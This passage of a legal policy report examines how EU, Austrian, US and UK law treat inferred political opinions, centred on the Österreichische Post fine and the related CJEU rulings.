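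Deletion doesn't require that, and people can demand it when a company had no right to make the guess. Österreichische Post deleted the affinities it had inferred after the regulator intervened, except those it needed for legal disputes.

### Seven years of argument over a fine

The public learned about the affinities in January 2019, when the investigative platform Addendum reported that the company was selling customers' data, according to DW's *Austrian Post hit with fine for selling data* (2019). The data protection authority opened an investigation that month and in February ordered the company to stop. In October it imposed a fine, which went through three more rounds of proceedings.

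| Date | Decision-maker | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Data protection authority | €18 million |
| November 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | None |
| December 2024 | Federal Administrative Court | €16 million |
| June 2026 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof | €13 million |

The Federal Administrative Court agreed that the company had broken the law but cancelled the first fine because, according to Mondaq's *Developments in Austrian case law data privacy breaches and the GDPR*, the authority hadn't also established that individual people were responsible. The authority appealed, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof paused the case to wait for a CJEU ruling on Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company. In December 2023 the CJEU held that regulators can fine a company without first identifying a responsible individual, provided the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof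 then sent the Austrian case back for a new decision.

Its final judgment, dated 24 June 2026, upheld a finding of gross negligence. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's official summary, *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), the company's data protection staff had reviewed the affinities beforehand but wrongly concluded that they weren't personal data, and so never considered whether they were sensitive. The court counted the review in the company's favour when it set the fine.

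The company had calculated political affinities for about 2.2 million people, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, so the fine comes to about €5.90 per person. The penalty for the political guesses alone was smaller, because the case also covered the misuse of data on how often people received parcels. The ruling helps other people mostly as a precedent, because a company that sells similar scores today can't plausibly claim that the law is unclear.

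### Compensation for the person concerned

The man linked to the Freedom Party sued for €1,000. The company hadn't shared the label with anyone else, but he said it had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise*. Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR infringement alone entitled him to compensation, and whether minor distress was enough.

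In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), the CJEU held on 4 May 2023 that a claimant seeking compensation must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between the two. The damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. National law determines the amount, provided that it treats claims under EU law no worse than similar domestic ones and that claimants can exercise their right to compensation in practice.

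The ruling helps people who can describe how a guess affected them, but it does little for those who never found out about the guess, since they can hardly have been upset by it. The sums are also small. A regional court in Feldkirch awarded another person €800 over the affinities, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, but an appeal court overturned the award. For most people, then, a complaint to a regulator is more realistic than a lawsuit.

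### What companies and campaigns may do with it

Three newer EU laws restrict particular uses of inferred opinions. They apply in addition to the GDPR.

| Law | What it bans | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Advertising on online platforms based on profiling with sensitive data | February 2024 |
| Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, Article 18 | Targeting online political advertising by profiling with sensitive data | October 2025 |
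| AI Act, Article 5(1)(g) | Using biometric data to categorise individuals by political opinion and some other sensitive traits | February 2025 |

The Digital Services Act bans a social network from showing a user advertisements based on her inferred politics, even if she consents. The ban has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. It covers only advertisements, so a network that uses the same inference to choose which of her friends' posts to show her has to comply with the GDPR but not with this ban. Very small platforms are exempt, and a chatbot that answers one user in private may not count as an online platform.

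The political advertising regulation goes further and restricts the use of ordinary personal data. Anyone who targets an online political advertisement may use only data collected from the person being targeted, and only with that person's explicit consent for that purpose. A campaign can't buy a list of ages and addresses and use it to choose who sees its online advertisements. The targeting rules don't cover letters or doorstep visits, so using Österreichische Post's affinities to send paper mail would break the GDPR but not these rules. Parties can still write to their own members and subscribers.

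The AI Act's ban on inferring political opinions doesn't cover the methods in this report, because it applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a way of walking. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 for the Act's related ban on recognising emotions at work and in schools, analysing the rhythm of someone's typing counts as biometric, but analysing what she typed doesn't. By the same logic, using a program to infer an employee's politics from her photograph is illegal, while inferring them from her emails is a matter for data protection and employment law.

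Parliament approved amendments to simplify the Act in June 2026 that keep its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly. This would have removed much of the protection for inferred opinions and undone most of the effect of C-184/20. The Commission dropped the idea before it published the proposal.

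The published version keeps the existing categories but adds an exception for developing and operating AI. A developer would have to try to keep sensitive data out of its training material and delete any that it found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to prevent the model from using the data in its answers. The exception is meant for sensitive data included by accident, so it would be hard to argue that it covers a model built to infer people's politics.

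The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about a person wouldn't count as personal for an organisation that couldn't identify her. This matters for survey archives and anonymous forum posts. Lermen and colleagues' experiments suggest that an organisation with a good language model could identify some authors it couldn't have identified a few years ago. Under the narrower definition, the same data might therefore stop being personal and later become personal again.

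The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the present definition of personal data and adds safeguards to the new uses of sensitive data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy in Parliament, so the text could still change a great deal. Until the institutions agree, the GDPR applies as it stands.

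### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to the European approach. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting, for example, her preferences, attitudes and psychological trends.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in a formal opinion in March 2022 that when someone asks a business what it knows about her, it has to disclose the inferences it holds, including those it generated itself and those it drew from public records. An inference that it doesn't use for a profile is exempt, such as a full postcode worked out from an address to deliver a parcel. The business can keep its algorithm secret, but it can't withhold an inference just by calling it a trade secret. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually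 give such opinions weight.

California's law gives people more power to see what businesses infer about them than to control it. People can have a business delete information it collected from them, but this right probably does not cover what the business inferred. They can also tell a business to limit its use of "sensitive" information, which includes religious beliefs and union membership but not political opinions. The law generally applies only to larger businesses and data traders. It does not cover universities, most charities or political campaigns.

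Other states have dealt with inferences more explicitly, though mainly for other traits.

| State | Rule on inferences |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Businesses generally need consent to infer religion, health, ethnicity, sexual orientation or citizenship |
| Washington | Health data include health information inferred from other data, including by machine learning |
| Connecticut | Since July 2026, people can ask to see inferences about them |
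| Minnesota | People can question the result of profiling that leads to an important decision |

A broker could therefore need consent in Colorado to label someone a Catholic but not to label her a Republican. This difference exists partly because American campaigns rely on scored voter files. In many states, party registration is also open to campaigns or the public.

Federal enforcement has relied on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling information about people's political activities, religious views and medical decisions that it had inferred from their phones' locations. The final order, from January 2025, restricts the company's use of data on visits to sensitive places such as churches and union offices. Regulators can therefore act against the sale of inferred opinions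 without a special law, but the order binds only Gravy Analytics.

Congress has considered broader bills but did not pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which would have covered data derived from other data, or the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A new bill's effect on inferred opinions would depend mainly on whether it covers derived data, lists political opinions as sensitive, and overrides stronger state laws. Supporters of earlier bills have disagreed about overriding state laws.

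Acting on an inference may be illegal even if the inference is correct and was obtained lawfully, but here too the law gives political opinions weak protection. Federal law forbids private employers to discriminate by religion, sex or race, but not by political opinion. Some states and cities, including Washington, D.C., do forbid political discrimination.

### More room for parties in Britain

Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the European Union, but its Data Protection Act 2018 gives political parties an exception. A registered party may process data revealing people's political opinions without their consent if it needs the data for its political activities. It may not do so if the processing is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, or if the person has told the party in writing to stop.

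A British party can therefore keep the kind of score that Österreichische Post had no right to sell. The exception reflects canvassers' long-standing practice of writing down who seems friendly. But people can object only if they know the party has scored them.

### The case against stricter rules

If all data that indirectly reveal an opinion are sensitive, almost all data might be sensitive. GPT-4o picked up political clues from mentions of Tesla and Taylor Swift, so a shop's sales records could in principle reveal its customers' politics. The shop can't ask for explicit consent to record each purchase. The Austrian exclusion of vague conclusions helps, but next year's model may draw a more precise conclusion from the same data. What the rule covers would keep changing as models improved, and a small business couldn't tell when it had begun to break it.

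The Austrian reasoning suggests that a survey institute also creates sensitive data about an identifiable respondent when it fills in an answer she declined to give. The GDPR's research exception can allow this, but its conditions depend partly on national law, so an international survey may have to meet several sets of conditions. A stricter rule could require separate consent to each kind of prediction, and refusals could make the survey less representative.

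Wei and Zhu's results suggest that a survey of 2,000 people that stopped using predictions would need 140 to 240 extra interviews to reach the same precision. The added expense would be significant but manageable. Rules that banned attaching predictions to named people, but allowed predictions in totals, would avoid most of it.

Strict rules can also make it harder to check for bias. To find out whether a chatbot gives conservatives worse answers than liberals, a researcher needs to know or infer its users' politics. The AI Act allows developers to use sensitive data to correct bias in some high-risk systems, under tight conditions, but outside researchers have no equally clear permission.

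Political newcomers may also be at a disadvantage. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the European Union in autumn 2025, shortly before the new regulation began to apply, and both blamed its requirements. A new party without a mailing list therefore loses a cheap way to find supporters, while an established party can still write to its members.

Business groups object mainly to the cost of compliance. The Commission has presented the Digital Omnibus as saving €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains that the Council's changes take the Omnibus in entirely the wrong direction (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). These complaints concern data rules in general, so they give little indication of the cost of protecting inferred opinions. On the other side, a coalition including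 the French human rights league LDH urged lawmakers in November 2026 not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

In the United States, stricter rules might also violate the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and it treated creating and sharing information as speech. A company could argue that its guess about a voter is speech too. A law that banned only harmful uses of the guess, such as refusing someone a flat, would be easier to defend than one that banned guessing.

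### Where the rules don't reach

The GDPR's research exception covers a project's own work but doesn't prevent others from using the results. A university can lawfully train a model on survey answers and publish it if the model doesn't contain personal data. An employer may then run the model on a job applicant's posts without the university ever knowing. The employer needs its own legal basis for doing so and probably lacks one.

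The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. A man who downloads an open model and runs it on his neighbour's posts out of curiosity is probably exempt. The exemption doesn't cover a landlord who does the same to decide whether to renew a tenant's lease. But the model runs on his own computer and leaves no record with any company, so a regulator has almost no way of finding out, and the ban is hard to enforce.

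**Security and policing.** National security falls outside both the GDPR and the AI Act. European police forces follow a separate directive, which allows them to process data revealing political opinions only when strictly necessary. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorises it, or unless the record falls within authorised law enforcement. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so foreign students and other visa holders, whose monitoring is the subject of the lawsuits described earlier, can't rely on it.

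People can use most of these rights only if they know that a guess exists. Under the GDPR, they can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, and the CJEU has strengthened that right. In 2023, in another case against Österreichische Post, the court held that a person is generally entitled to know exactly who received his data. In 2025 it held that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. From January 2027, Californians will have comparable rights when automated systems make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them.

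But people have to suspect a particular organisation before they can ask it for their data. The GDPR changes proposed in the Digital Omnibus could make asking harder. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded the Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights. It also notes that Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work.

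If a chatbot stores "leans conservative" in a user's profile, she can ask to see it. If it instead adjusts an answer because of something in its hidden states, the inference may disappear once the answer is written, and nobody has put it into words or saved it under her name. The Austrian ruling concerned a value that the company had recorded beside a name, and no court seems to have decided whether the GDPR covers an inference that is never recorded this way.
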